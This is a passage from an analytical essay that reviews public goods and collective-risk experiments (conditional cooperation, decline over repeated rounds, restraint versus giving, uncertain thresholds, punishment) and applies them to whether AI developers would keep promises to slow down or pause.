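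Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that Wang's experiments had no comparison group with the usual, shorter instructions. They also pointed to earlier evidence that people misjudge what is best for the group as well as what is best for themselves, so confusion could lower contributions as well as raise them. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) had already questioned the common claim that confusion always biases estimates of cooperation upwards. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Reply to Strømland et al*, maintained that researchers should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

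In 2026, Hausladen and colleagues still described the question as unresolved, with many researchers favoring a mixture of confusion and social preferences. The Prague results support this mixed explanation. The last step of the argument from computers is weak because a response that appears with both computers and humans can still be stronger with humans, as it was in Lausanne and Prague. If norms or habits explain part of how people behave with computers, that part may also matter outside the laboratory, since people must have brought those norms or habits with them.

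A person's type may also be less stable than a single table suggests. Hausladen and colleagues analyzed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public goods games and classified 21 percent of the players as "Switchers", who often switched between cooperating and defecting. The label comes from a statistical model of their choices, which cannot show why they switched.

### Why beliefs decide the outcome

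Conditional cooperators who expect little from others contribute little, so average contributions can hide how many conditional cooperators a group has. In the three-country experiment, the American sample had nearly twice as many conditional cooperators as the Austrian and Japanese samples, yet average unconditional contributions did not differ significantly (8.1, 7.5 and 7.2 tokens, respectively). When choosing their unconditional contributions, students had to guess what the others would do, and conditional cooperators in all three samples contributed about 9 tokens.

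The logic is clearer in a simplified version of the Zurich game, where each of four players contributes either all 20 tokens or nothing. Contributing always lowers a player's own earnings by 12 tokens. Suppose a player dislikes taking advantage of three contributors as much as losing *g* tokens. If the other three contribute, the player gets 32 tokens by contributing or the equivalent of 44 − *g* by not contributing, and so prefers to contribute when *g* is above 12. If none of the others contributes, there is nobody to take advantage of, so the player prefers keeping 20 tokens to ending up with 8.

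Four players like this have two stable outcomes, everyone contributing and nobody contributing. The money payoffs still form a social dilemma, but the players' preferences make the game what game theorists call an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. If a player believes that the other three will all contribute with probability *p*, and that otherwise none will, contributing is better when *p* × *g* is more than 12. The player must therefore be more than 75 percent confident that the others will contribute when *g* is 16, but only more than 40 percent confident when *g* is 30. Willing cooperators may all contribute nothing if each doubts the others.

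Wolff (2017) shows that when players can choose any amount, two perfect conditional cooperators have an equilibrium wherever both contribute the same fraction of their money, so any level of cooperation can be stable. But most people match others' contributions imperfectly. If everyone gives half of what they expect from the others, an expectation of 10 tokens leads to contributions of 5, an expectation of 5 leads to 2.5, and only zero is stable. This is one explanation for why contributions usually decline over repeated rounds.

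People's contributions correlate strongly with what they expect others to contribute. In the first round of a repeated game that Granulo and colleagues ran, participants contributed about one more token for each additional token they expected from others, and these expectations accounted for roughly 70 percent of the variation in contributions. Some of the causation may run the other way, since people who plan to contribute may assume that others will too.

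Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, found something close to two stable outcomes among 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. Participants played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Contributions separated early into a high path and a low one. People rarely switched paths afterwards, though drops from high to low were more common than recoveries. Groups were very likely to finish high if about 60 percent of their members contributed more than the norm in the first few rounds.

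The early majority may not have caused the later cooperation, because a group with many steady cooperators would contribute a lot throughout the game anyway. To separate these explanations, Papamichalis and colleagues used statistical methods that rely on the near-random makeup of the groups. They estimated that a change in what a player's partners gave in one round shifted the player's own contribution in the next round almost one for one. Because the groups stayed together, some of that matching may have been selfish, as in tit-for-tat.

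### From contribution tables to developers' statements

When a developer says it would slow down if its rivals did, it is in effect filling in one row of a contribution table. But the conditions under which it answers make its answer much less informative than a student's answer in an experiment.

The students in Zurich could not know which row of their table would count, whereas a company often has a good idea whether its condition will be met. If it expects at least one rival not to slow down, it can promise to slow down when everyone else does with little risk of having to do so. The students also decided without seeing each other's tables, so their answers could not influence anyone. Company leaders speak in public, which gives a free rider good reason to say that it would match its rivals' restraint. The statement might persuade them to slow down first, and even if it doesn't, it might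 please regulators and employees.

People's answers about how they would cooperate can be accurate even when no money depends on them. After the Zurich experiment, Fischbacher and colleagues asked the students to fill in the table again without payment, and the answers were almost identical. The match may not hold in other settings, though, because these students had just given the same answers for money and had nobody to impress.

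A company that sincerely says it will match its rivals' restraint may still be motivated only by profit, since matching them could be profitable. As long as companies can watch each other and expect to go on competing, a purely commercial company would behave just like a conditional cooperator. The two would behave differently if they could defect in secret or believed they were about to win a lead that no rival could close. A joint slowdown would be hardest to maintain in those situations, and public statements are least useful for predicting how a company would act in them.

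The 61 percent figure is also a poor estimate of the chance that a given developer is a conditional cooperator. A company with analysts and lawyers is unlikely to misread its payoffs the way a student might in a 70-minute session, so the part of the laboratory result that comes from confusion may not carry over. Conditional cooperation depends on the payoffs, too. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* compares games in which one player responds to another's move. Most of the second movers changed their strategy from game to game, and they cooperated conditionally less often when they had more to gain from defecting. A developer would have a great deal to gain from defecting if it could take the lead while its rivals held back.

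The role of expectations carries over better to AI developers. A developer that races may be a free rider, or it may be willing to slow down but convinced that the others won't, and its conduct looks the same either way. Statements of support for slowing down could therefore matter if they change what each company expects the others to do, even though they are weak evidence of anyone's preferences. Sacrifices that rivals can verify should change those expectations more.

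The form of restraint may also matter. A pause resembles the all-or-nothing game, in which willing players can settle on full cooperation if they trust one another enough. Pacing is a matter of degree, so each company could go slightly faster than it believes its rivals are going and still think it is doing its share. Imperfect matching lowers contributions in the laboratory in the same way.

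## Why cooperation declines over time

When the same people play a public goods game for several rounds and can neither talk nor punish free riders, they usually start by contributing a good part of their money and then contribute less and less. In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) recorded a typical case among students in Michigan, who played in groups of five with 50 tokens each per round and a marginal per capita return of 0.5. Groups that stayed together for ten rounds contributed 24.1 tokens per person in the first round and 5.8 in the last, when 70 percent of the players contributed nothing.

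Andreoni tested two explanations for the decline. Players might need practice to see that keeping their tokens earns them the most. Or selfish players might see this from the start, contribute early so that their partners keep contributing, and stop as the end approaches. If the second explanation were right, people whose groups changed after every round should have contributed less than those who stayed in the same group, because they had no lasting partners to influence. Instead, they contributed more in all ten rounds, and still gave an average of 12.2 tokens in the last.

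To test the learning explanation, Andreoni told some players after round ten that they had finished early and would play another ten rounds. People who had learned that free riding earns more should have kept free riding. Instead, the fixed groups returned to within 0.2 tokens of their first-round average and stayed close to their original path for three more rounds, until Andreoni stopped the game to save money. In the changing groups, contributions rose from 9.9 to 14.5 tokens but fell to 5.3 within two rounds. Only three fixed groups restarted, so the size of their recovery is uncertain. Andreoni also cites an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment in which cooperation still rebounded after 25 repetitions of the whole game.

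*Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) found a similar pattern over five years among 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone. They borrowed in groups of about five, and if a group failed to repay in full, all its members lost access to future credit. Each member could therefore gain by paying a little less and leaving the others to cover the gap. Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of the scheduled payment that arrived within 30 days fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month, then rose by 4.24 points when the new loan began. Payments declined faster with each new loan.

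A new loan also brought new money, and the lender's staff reminded each group of its shared responsibility. But lack of cash probably doesn't explain the pattern, because the pattern also appeared when Sabin and colleagues measured only how promptly a group paid anything at all. Learning doesn't explain it well either, since payments recovered at each restart even though the rules and most members stayed the same, and some groups failed years after their first loan. In interviews, borrowers described members who grew "tired of paying", and the researchers concluded that motivation wears down. Part of that decline in motivation may have come from seeing others pay less.

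### How imperfect matching lowers contributions

Conditional cooperation can produce a decline even if nobody's motivation changes. For example, each conditional cooperator in a group of four might contribute 15 tokens in the first round and then, in every later round, match the other three members' average contribution from the round before. If there is no free rider, everyone contributes 15 tokens every round. If one member is a free rider who contributes nothing, each of the others sees an average of (15 + 15 + 0) / 3 = 10 and contributes 10 tokens in the second round.

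| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matching, no free rider | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Full matching, one free rider | 15 | 10 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| 80 percent matching, no free rider | 15 | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| 80 percent matching, one free rider | 15 | 8 | 4.3 | 2.3 |

The table shows what each conditional cooperator contributes. Contributions fall faster with a single free rider than when conditional cooperators match only 80 percent of what others give, but either is enough to bring contributions towards zero. Misreading what others gave can start the same decline.

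Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested this account with 140 students in Zurich. Each student filled in a contribution table and also played ten rounds of the four-person, 20-token game in groups that changed every round. In each round, the students predicted what the others would contribute and earned a little extra for accuracy. Their predictions followed a simple rule:

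new belief = 0.57 × old belief + 0.42 × others' last contribution + 0.12.

The two weights add up to almost 1, so updating alone does not make beliefs fall. When the researchers simulated players who updated their beliefs in this way but contributed as much as they expected others to, contributions stayed near the 8 tokens at which the real students had started. When the simulated players instead followed the students' own tables and the way the students had acted on their beliefs, contributions fell along almost the same path as in the experiment. Slow updating delayed the decline, since simulated players who expected the others to repeat their last contributions stopped cooperating much sooner than the students did.

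Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that free riders speed up the decline but are not necessary for it. When they gave every simulated player the same average table, they found almost the same decline, except in the last rounds. This is weaker support than it seems, because the average includes the zeros entered by free riders, who were 23 percent of the students. The simulation therefore spread their influence across the group instead of removing it. The conclusion still holds after a rough correction. The average table rose by 0.425 tokens for each token the others contributed, and leaving out the free riders raises this to about 0.55, still well short of full matching.

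The students were more generous in the ten rounds than in their tables, especially in the early rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter's combined estimates imply that students contributed about 0.77 tokens more for each additional token they expected from the others, close to the 80 percent in the example.

If players give less because they see others giving less, hiding the others' contributions should prevent the decline. Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues (2009), in *Selfish-biased conditional cooperation*, tested this with 36 students in Bari, who played ten rounds in fixed groups of three. Half learned after each round what their partners had contributed, and the other half learned nothing until the end. The two halves started by contributing similar shares of their money, 35 and 39 percent. Those with feedback gave less over time and averaged 24 percent across the ten rounds, while those without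 it averaged 41 percent and showed no significant decline.

Strategic generosity cannot explain the higher figure, because students cannot influence partners who receive no feedback. The experiment is less useful for studying learning, because the students without feedback did not see their own earnings either and so could not learn from them.

Most of the Bari students expected their partners to give more than they gave themselves, and on average they overestimated what their partners would give, so feedback was disappointing. Developers may be in the opposite position. A company that assumes its rivals are racing could learn from outside evaluators that they are showing more restraint than it expected, and then greater openness might raise cooperation.

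### Whether people also become less willing to cooperate

This account assumes that people's willingness to match others stays the same while their expectations change. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* argues instead that people mainly learn to serve their own interests. The restart effect is evidence against the simplest version of that view, but not every version. As Andreoni noted, a player may have learned that free riding pays in a final round without working out, by backward induction, that it also pays in earlier rounds. It makes sense for that player to contribute again after a restart.

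Half of Fischbacher and Gächter's students filled in their tables after the ten rounds, and their answers were much like those of the students who did so before, which suggests stable preferences. But Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, found considerable change when they asked the same people in every round. Their 134 participants in Trento played a two-person game in which each could send the other 0, 50 or 100 tokens, and the experimenters tripled whatever was sent. In each of ten rounds, with partners drawn at random, participants stated how they would respond to each amount the other person might send first.

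In the first round, 67 percent of the participants were conditional cooperators. Only 30 percent of those who began by matching every amount exactly still chose that strategy most often in the last five rounds, compared with 77 percent of those who began by sending nothing regardless of what the other person did. Many conditional cooperators became free riders, and almost nobody moved the other way. Participants' expectations about their partners explained part of the shift, but a clear downward trend remained after the researchers accounted for them.

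Cooperation may have declined because people withdrew their goodwill after discovering that others would not return it. To test this, Andreozzi and colleagues showed some participants the full strategy of the person they had just played. This made no measurable difference, so the researchers leaned towards learning as the explanation. They could not rule out a strategic motive, because each session had only about 22 people. Participants had some chance of meeting again, which gave them some reason to appear cooperative at first.

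Participants' beliefs about what others will do and their own willingness to cooperate probably both change. How much each contributes to the decline matters for AI developers because a company that has already calculated what it would gain by racing has less left to learn. The experiments might therefore overstate both how willing such a company would be to cooperate at first and how much that willingness would fall.

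### Known and unknown endings

In a game with no known end, whether cooperation pays a selfish player depends on how likely the game is to continue. Suppose that in the Zurich game each player contributes either 20 tokens or nothing, and that after every round the game continues with probability *δ*. The other three players contribute everything until somebody fails to, and then nothing ever again. A player who defects earns 44 tokens instead of 32, a gain of 12, but then earns 20 instead of 32 in every later round, a loss of 12 each time. The expected number of later rounds is *δ* / (1 − *δ*), so cooperating pays if

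12 × *δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 12,

which means that *δ* must be at least 0.5. The player may doubt the others, however. If they are equally likely to follow this strategy or never to contribute at all, a cooperator risks losing 12 tokens in the first round for nothing, and *δ* must be at least two-thirds.

In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data on 2,415 people who played prisoner's dilemmas, most of them in games that a random draw could end after any round. They looked at the first round of each person's seventh game, when players had some experience. Where the payoffs and the chance of another round made cooperation unprofitable for selfish players, 14 percent cooperated. Where cooperation could be profitable, 49 percent did. The share was only 56 percent even when cooperation also passed a stricter test that allows for doubt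 about what the other player will do. The prospect of many more rounds can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players, but many people still don't cooperate.

As people gained experience, they responded much more strongly to the chance of future rounds. Using payoffs from an early experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 percent increased first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in people's first game, and from 20 to 81 percent by their fifteenth.

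When players know which round is the last, backward induction predicts that selfish players will never cooperate. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with fixed-length games of the same expected length, and found significantly more cooperation when the end was random. The evidence from public goods games is weaker. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite one experiment in which a random ending did not raise contributions overall, though contributions fell less between the first round and the last.

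Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed five earlier experiments on games with a known last round and ran a new one. With practice, people came to cooperate as long as their partner did, up to some round near the end, and to defect from then on. As they played more games, they slowly moved that round earlier, as backward induction would suggest. But in games of more than eight rounds, average cooperation rose with experience. Beginners often switched between cooperating and defecting, and as they stopped doing so, cooperation rose in the early rounds even while it fell in the later ones. Players seem to anticipate some of this. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, found that people expected their partners' behavior to develop differently depending on whether the game had a known end.

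### Whether the AI race has a last round

Developers will not get to repeat the AI race 15 times, so experiments with beginners may be the better guide. The horizon makes less difference among beginners. But a company can employ people to think through the endgame in advance, which students rarely do in their first game.

The AI race may have a finishing line, such as a decisive lead for one company or AI systems that improve themselves, and some developers expect to reach it within a few years. But nobody knows exactly when, so the race is more like a game that ends after a random number of rounds than one with ten announced rounds.

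How much the future matters to a company then depends on how quickly its rivals can respond. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the race will end within a year. If rivals would take three months to notice a broken promise and speed up, there is an 84 percent chance that the race will still be on when they do. If they would take a year, the chance is 50 percent. With the payoffs of the Zurich example, a 50 percent chance is only just enough for cooperation between players who fully trust each other, and too low for players who have doubts.

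Those payoffs are probably too favorable to cooperation. In the laboratory, a random draw ends the game whatever the players do, whereas a developer that defects can bring the end closer and improve its chance of winning. It would then keep its gains without facing retaliation. If the gain from defecting once were four times what each later round of cooperation is worth, *δ* would have to be at least 0.8 for cooperation to be worthwhile. The risk of a catastrophe weakens the incentive to defect, since a developer gains nothing by finishing first if the outcome is a disaster for everyone.

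Others would say that the companies face each other indefinitely. The leaders are only months apart, so a company that falls behind with one model can catch up with the next. The companies also compete for the same customers, staff and chips year after year. If no lead becomes permanent, a company that breaks a promise will face its rivals' response. This view fits the industry's record so far better than the idea of a decisive lead does, but that record predates the automation of AI research by AI. An open-ended relationship also does not guarantee cooperation. The lender in Sierra Leone set no limit on the number of loans, and repayments still declined.

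The companies' beliefs about the ending matter more than which belief is right. If even one developer expects to win a permanent lead soon, rivals that suspect this have reason to defect before it does. Cooperation would then be weakest just before the most dangerous systems arrive. Anthropic's commitments to delay begin to apply at about that stage, so the pressure to abandon them would be greatest soon after they took effect.

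The terms of an agreement can make this problem better or worse. A joint pause with a fixed end date creates a last round, and each company has reason to prepare for the restart before the others do. Pachocki's proposed limits would leave the end uncertain because they depend on a technical milestone. Developers could also renew their promises at regular intervals. The restart effect suggests this might revive cooperation for a time, although in Sierra Leone each revival faded faster than the last.

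## Refraining from taking, and avoiding a shared disaster

In the standard public goods game, players pay into an empty pool and share what it earns. A developer that pauses is instead refraining from an action, and the benefit is avoiding a disaster. These differences can affect how real people behave, though they wouldn't matter to players who cared only about final payoffs. People tend to match each other's restraint less readily than each other's contributions. But they cooperate far more reliably when they know exactly what would trigger a shared loss.

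### Giving to a pool and leaving it alone

In *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle*, Andreoni (1994) changed only the description of the game. Eighty students from economics classes played ten rounds in groups of five, with the groups changing every round. Each student had 60 tokens per round and earned one cent for each token kept, while each token put into the pool earned every group member half a cent. Half the students read that tokens in the pool would benefit the others. The other half read that each token they kept would cost every other member half a cent, and they received an automatic 120 cents a round to keep the payoffs the same.

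Students who read about benefits contributed 34 percent of their tokens on average, while those who read about harm contributed 16 percent. By the last round the figures were 21 percent and 1 percent. Confusion probably doesn't explain the difference, because all but one of the 80 students could work out afterwards which choices would earn them the most. Andreoni concluded that the pleasure of helping others is a stronger motive than the discomfort of harming them. In an earlier market experiment that he cites, every trade lowered all the traders' earnings, and they basically ignored the damage. That result is discouraging because AI developers also create risk as a side effect of ordinary business.

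Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, varied where the tokens started to compare provision problems, in which people have to create a public good, with maintenance problems, in which the good already exists and people have to avoid using it up. The provision game was the familiar one, with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token. In the maintenance game, all 80 tokens began in the pool and each player could withdraw up to 20. A player who withdrew 5 tokens was in the same position as one who had contributed 15 in the provision game.

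The researchers used contribution tables to classify 704 students in Nottingham, and 288 of them then played the game once. The same team's *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2022) repeated the comparison online with 703 Americans.

| | Provision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators, Nottingham | 64% | 42% |
| Conditional cooperators, United States | 80% | 67% |
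| Free riders, Nottingham | 17% | 28% |
| Free riders, United States | 8% | 17% |
| Tokens in the pool after one game, Nottingham | 41% | 30% |
| Tokens in the pool after one game, United States | 52% | 39% |

Other students in Nottingham played 27 rounds without knowing how many there would be. When cooperating meant giving tokens, fixed groups ended up with about twice as many in the pool as groups that changed every round (16.9 against 8.2). When it meant leaving tokens in the pool, the difference was smaller (10.6 against 7.0) and not statistically significant. Expecting to meet the same partners again may therefore encourage restraint less than it encourages giving.

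Some earlier comparisons of giving and taking found more cooperation in the taking version, and others found no difference. To see why the results differed, Gächter and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments of typical size by drawing at random from their own participants' answers. Maintenance produced less cooperation in 70 percent of them, and the average shortfall was only about 9 percent. A single experiment with 60 people in each version could therefore easily miss the effect or find its opposite. The simulation cannot show that other populations share the Nottingham students' attitudes, but the American results suggest that some do.

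People also judge the same outcome differently in the two games. Participants in the 2022 study rated leaving 20 tokens in the pool as less kind than putting 20 in, and taking everything as less unkind than giving nothing. If restraint looks less generous, others may feel less obliged to reciprocate. Confusion explains part of the gap in conditional cooperation. In the provision game, 14 percent of students answered wrongly when asked how to earn the most if the others contributed everything, compared with 6 percent in the maintenance game. Some of the gap remained after accounting for such mistakes.

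Being able to take does not make people more selfish in every setting. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) pools 39 experiments based on the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. Dictators who could take from the other person left that person with more money than dictators who could give. A dictator is not responding to anyone's earlier kindness and faces one identifiable victim. The weak point in maintenance games therefore seems to be reciprocity, rather than a general readiness to take.

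### Whether a pause is a gift

A pause looks like a maintenance problem, because the world is not yet exposed to the most dangerous systems and will stay that way if every developer holds back. If that is right, the Nottingham figure of 42 percent is a better starting point than 64 percent for estimating how many people would match others' restraint.

But the match is imperfect. In the maintenance game, the pool stays full if everybody does nothing, whereas the danger from AI grows if everybody carries on as usual. To pause, a company has to interrupt its plans, disappoint investors and leave expensive chips idle. That may feel to its managers much more like giving something up than like leaving something alone. Paying for safety research that rivals can use is clearly provision.

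How rivals see the pause could matter as much as how it feels to the company. Rivals may see a delay as a contribution if the company announces it, explains it and says what it cost, but they would see nothing if the company quietly never trained a model. No experiment here tested companies, and *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, which found further differences between the two dilemmas, calls for field studies. A company that cares only about profit would also not care how the pause was described. The framing results are relevant to the people inside companies who would willingly make a sacrifice if others did.

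### A target that the group must reach together

In the standard game, each extra token does a little more good. Avoiding a disaster may instead depend almost entirely on whether the group does enough. Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game, which works this way, in 2008. Six players receive 40 euros each, and in each of ten rounds they each pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 euros, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, the payments are not refunded and each player also risks losing the rest.

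A fair share is 20 euros, or 2 per round. The table shows what a player can expect to keep, depending on the chance of losing everything after a failure.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Pays 20, group succeeds | Pays nothing, group fails | Pays 20, group fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | €2 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | €18 |

Five of ten groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90 percent, one of ten did at 50 percent, and none did at 10 percent. The failures at the lower risks are not really failures of cooperation, because reaching the target would not have left the group better off on average. At 10 percent, six players who pay nothing can expect to keep 216 euros between them, while a group that reaches the target keeps 120. At 50 percent, the two amounts are equal. Only the 90 percent version clearly sets the group's interest against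 the temptation to let others pay.

In that version, a purely selfish player can sometimes do better by paying. If the other five players have paid 100 euros between them, the sixth can pay the missing 20 and keep 20, or pay nothing and keep 4 on average. In the Zurich game, by contrast, contributing all 20 tokens leaves a player 12 tokens worse off, whatever the others do.

Half the groups still failed, and two features of the payoffs help explain why. Any payment is wasted if the group falls short, so a player who expects failure has a reason not to pay. And if one player pays nothing while the other five pay 24 euros each, that player keeps 40, and the other five are still better off with 16 than with 4. Each player can therefore hope that the others will pay. Unequal resources give the players more to disagree about. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate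 change mitigation* repeated the 90 percent version with starting sums between 20 and 60 euros, and, as its title indicates, the burden was not shared fairly. AI developers also differ in how much they could lose by waiting, so it is not obvious how much delay would be fair for each.

The game suggests that a developer's estimate of the danger strongly affects whether it will slow down. Two companies with identical motives would behave differently if one put the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent and the other at 10 percent. The second might refuse to slow down even if it fully trusted its rivals.

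### When nobody knows where the danger line is

The players in the collective-risk game knew that 120 euros would make them safe. Barrett, an economist who studies climate treaties, argued that when the benefit of avoiding a known threshold is high enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". A country that did less than its share would bring the disaster on itself, so the treaty would not need penalties.

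Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how precisely players have to know the threshold for this to work. They had 500 students in Magdeburg play in groups of ten. Each student could buy 10 cheap chips at 10 cents and 10 expensive ones at 1 euro, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost 15 euros. In one version the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, a computerized wheel picked it afterwards from a range centered on 150, with every value equally likely.

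An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. Suppose that the others are doing their share and the group is about to reach the top of the range, where it would be completely safe. With a range of 145 to 155, one missing chip raises the chance of disaster by a tenth, which costs each player 0.1 × €15 = €1.50 on average. Buying the chip is worthwhile. With a range of 140 to 160, a missing chip raises the chance by only a twentieth, or 75 cents, and a selfish player leaves it out. In general, self-interest is enough if

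15 / (width of the range) ≥ 0.95,

so the dividing line is a width of about 15.8 chips. Below that width the players have a coordination problem, in which each wants to contribute if the others do. Above it they are back in a social dilemma. The missing chip still costs the ten players €7.50 between them in the 140 to 160 version, but its buyer would receive only a tenth of that benefit.

| Chips needed | Expected loss each player avoids with one more chip | Groups that avoided the disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
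|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 for the last chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None for certain; one group cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

The sharp drop between the second and third rows is the strongest evidence for the theory. The widest range is a less clean test because complete safety there required all 200 chips the players could buy. That problem hardly affects the narrower ranges, where complete safety required 155 and 160 chips.

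Before buying, the students had announced nonbinding pledges to their group. In a questionnaire afterwards, those with a narrow range mostly explained their pledges as signals of what they intended to give, and those with a wide range as a way to get others to contribute. Pledges were therefore more informative when the range was narrow. The position of AI developers who say they favor slowing down but disagree about where the danger begins resembles that of the students with a wide range.

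Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be reduced cooperation much less. Barrett and Dannenberg had found in 2012 that it left cooperation intact, while uncertainty about the threshold destroyed it. Expected losses help reconcile this with the collective-risk game. Lowering the risk of disaster from 90 percent to 10 percent reduces the expected loss, whereas a loss equally likely to be 10 or 20 euros still averages 15.

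### What a shared threshold would change for AI developers

AI developers don't agree on where the threshold is or how likely disaster is beyond it. The students in Magdeburg at least knew the range and the odds. Cooperation was especially poor in experiments where players did not know the odds either, although it helped when players signaled early that they were willing to contribute. There may also be no single threshold. In Gan's model, risk accumulates with every advance. If that is right, each month of delay helps a little, and the standard public goods game is the better guide.

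If a threshold exists, it may depend on the most capable system anyone builds rather than on the sum of everyone's efforts. One careless company could then cross it for all of them. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next 200 steps of progress, and a company considers a catastrophe 100 times as bad as one step is good. It will take the next step as long as the chance of crossing the threshold is below 1 percent. That chance starts at one in 200 and rises with each safe step, reaching 1 percent when 100 steps remain. A company that reasons this way will stop halfway, but it has a 50 percent chance of crossing the threshold before then. It will also stop only if it expects its rivals to stop, because its restraint is pointless if someone else takes the next step.

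A threshold that every developer could measure and believed in would remove most of this temptation. If all developers knew that step 120 meant disaster, even a selfish company would stop at 119, and a promise to stop there would be easy to believe. But the company would have less reason to stop any earlier. When the threshold was certain in Magdeburg, average contributions stayed close to the 150 chips the group needed. Developers who stopped that close to a threshold would have no margin if the measurement was wrong. Two of the ten groups missed even a known target, so developers would still have to coordinate.

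Better tests of dangerous capabilities would help only if they narrowed the uncertainty enough. Narrowing the range of uncertainty from 100 chips to 20 did not help any group in Magdeburg avoid disaster, though more players kept their pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that early warnings of climate tipping points may come late or be too unreliable to make the difference. Anthropic's inconclusive tests of biological knowledge are a similar case.

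Developers could also agree on a line without knowing where the real danger begins, as they would under Pachocki's common limits. Such a line would make it much easier to see who had broken the agreement. But crossing it would not necessarily bring disaster on a company, and one that believes the real danger lies further on would still gain by crossing. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when thresholds remain uncertain, countries have to create the deterrent themselves. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer and uses trade restrictions to enforce its limits.

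## Punishment, and groups that choose their own sanctions

If nature doesn't deter free riders, group members can try to. In the basic public goods game, all they can do is stop contributing, which hurts the other cooperators as well as the free rider. Economists have added a stage in which players can pay to reduce the earnings of particular people. This often raises contributions dramatically. But punishment uses up money, can provoke retaliation, and sometimes falls on the people who contributed most.

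### How the punishment stage works

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds of the four-person, 20-token game with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, students saw what each of the others in their group had contributed and could then assign each of them up to ten points. Each point cut the recipient's earnings for that round by 10 percent. The punisher paid from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. The screen listed the other players in a new random order each round, so nobody could build up a reputation.

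The punishment stage changed contributions a great deal. If everyone were selfish, it would have changed nothing, because a selfish player in a one-shot game would never pay for punishment points, and so nobody would have to fear punishment. The table shows the average contribution per person, in tokens.

| Groups | Ten rounds, no punishment | Ten rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
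|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5 percent of the students contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53 percent of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as the researchers introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it, so the threat mattered before anyone had carried it out. Students saw individual contributions only in the rounds with punishment, but earlier experiments suggest that this information doesn't raise contributions by itself.

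Most of the points went to people who gave less than the others. In the fixed groups, someone who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points. That would cut the earnings of a complete free rider among three full contributors from 44 tokens to about 14. The free rider would have earned 32 by contributing everything.

Fehr and Gächter later used a simpler price, which many other researchers adopted: a point costs the punisher one token and the recipient three. As before, withholding 20 tokens gains a player 12. In general, withholding *x* tokens gains 0.6*x*, and *P* points from the others cost 3*P*, so free riding is unprofitable when

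3*P* > 0.6*x*, or *P* > *x* / 5.

To make withholding 20 tokens unprofitable, the other three players must together assign the free rider more than four punishment points. Five points cost the punishers 5 tokens and the free rider 15, so the group loses 20 tokens. If the free rider then starts to contribute 20 tokens a round, the group gains 12 tokens per round and recovers its loss in two rounds.

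An individual punisher can recover the cost sooner. A player who buys all five points spends 5 tokens and gets 8 back from the pool as soon as the free rider contributes fully. In a fixed group, punishing can therefore be in a player's own interest, although each player would rather someone else did it. In changing groups, most of the benefit goes to strangers, so the punishment that Fehr and Gächter observed there is better evidence of altruistic punishment, paying to reduce another player's earnings with no material gain to oneself. They attribute it to anger at free riders.

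### Punishing people who cooperate

In some places, players also punish cooperators a good deal. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, using fixed groups and the simpler price of punishment. They looked for antisocial punishment, in which a player punishes someone who contributed as much as they did or more. It was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat. In some cities, players punished these contributors as harshly as they punished free riders.

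| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
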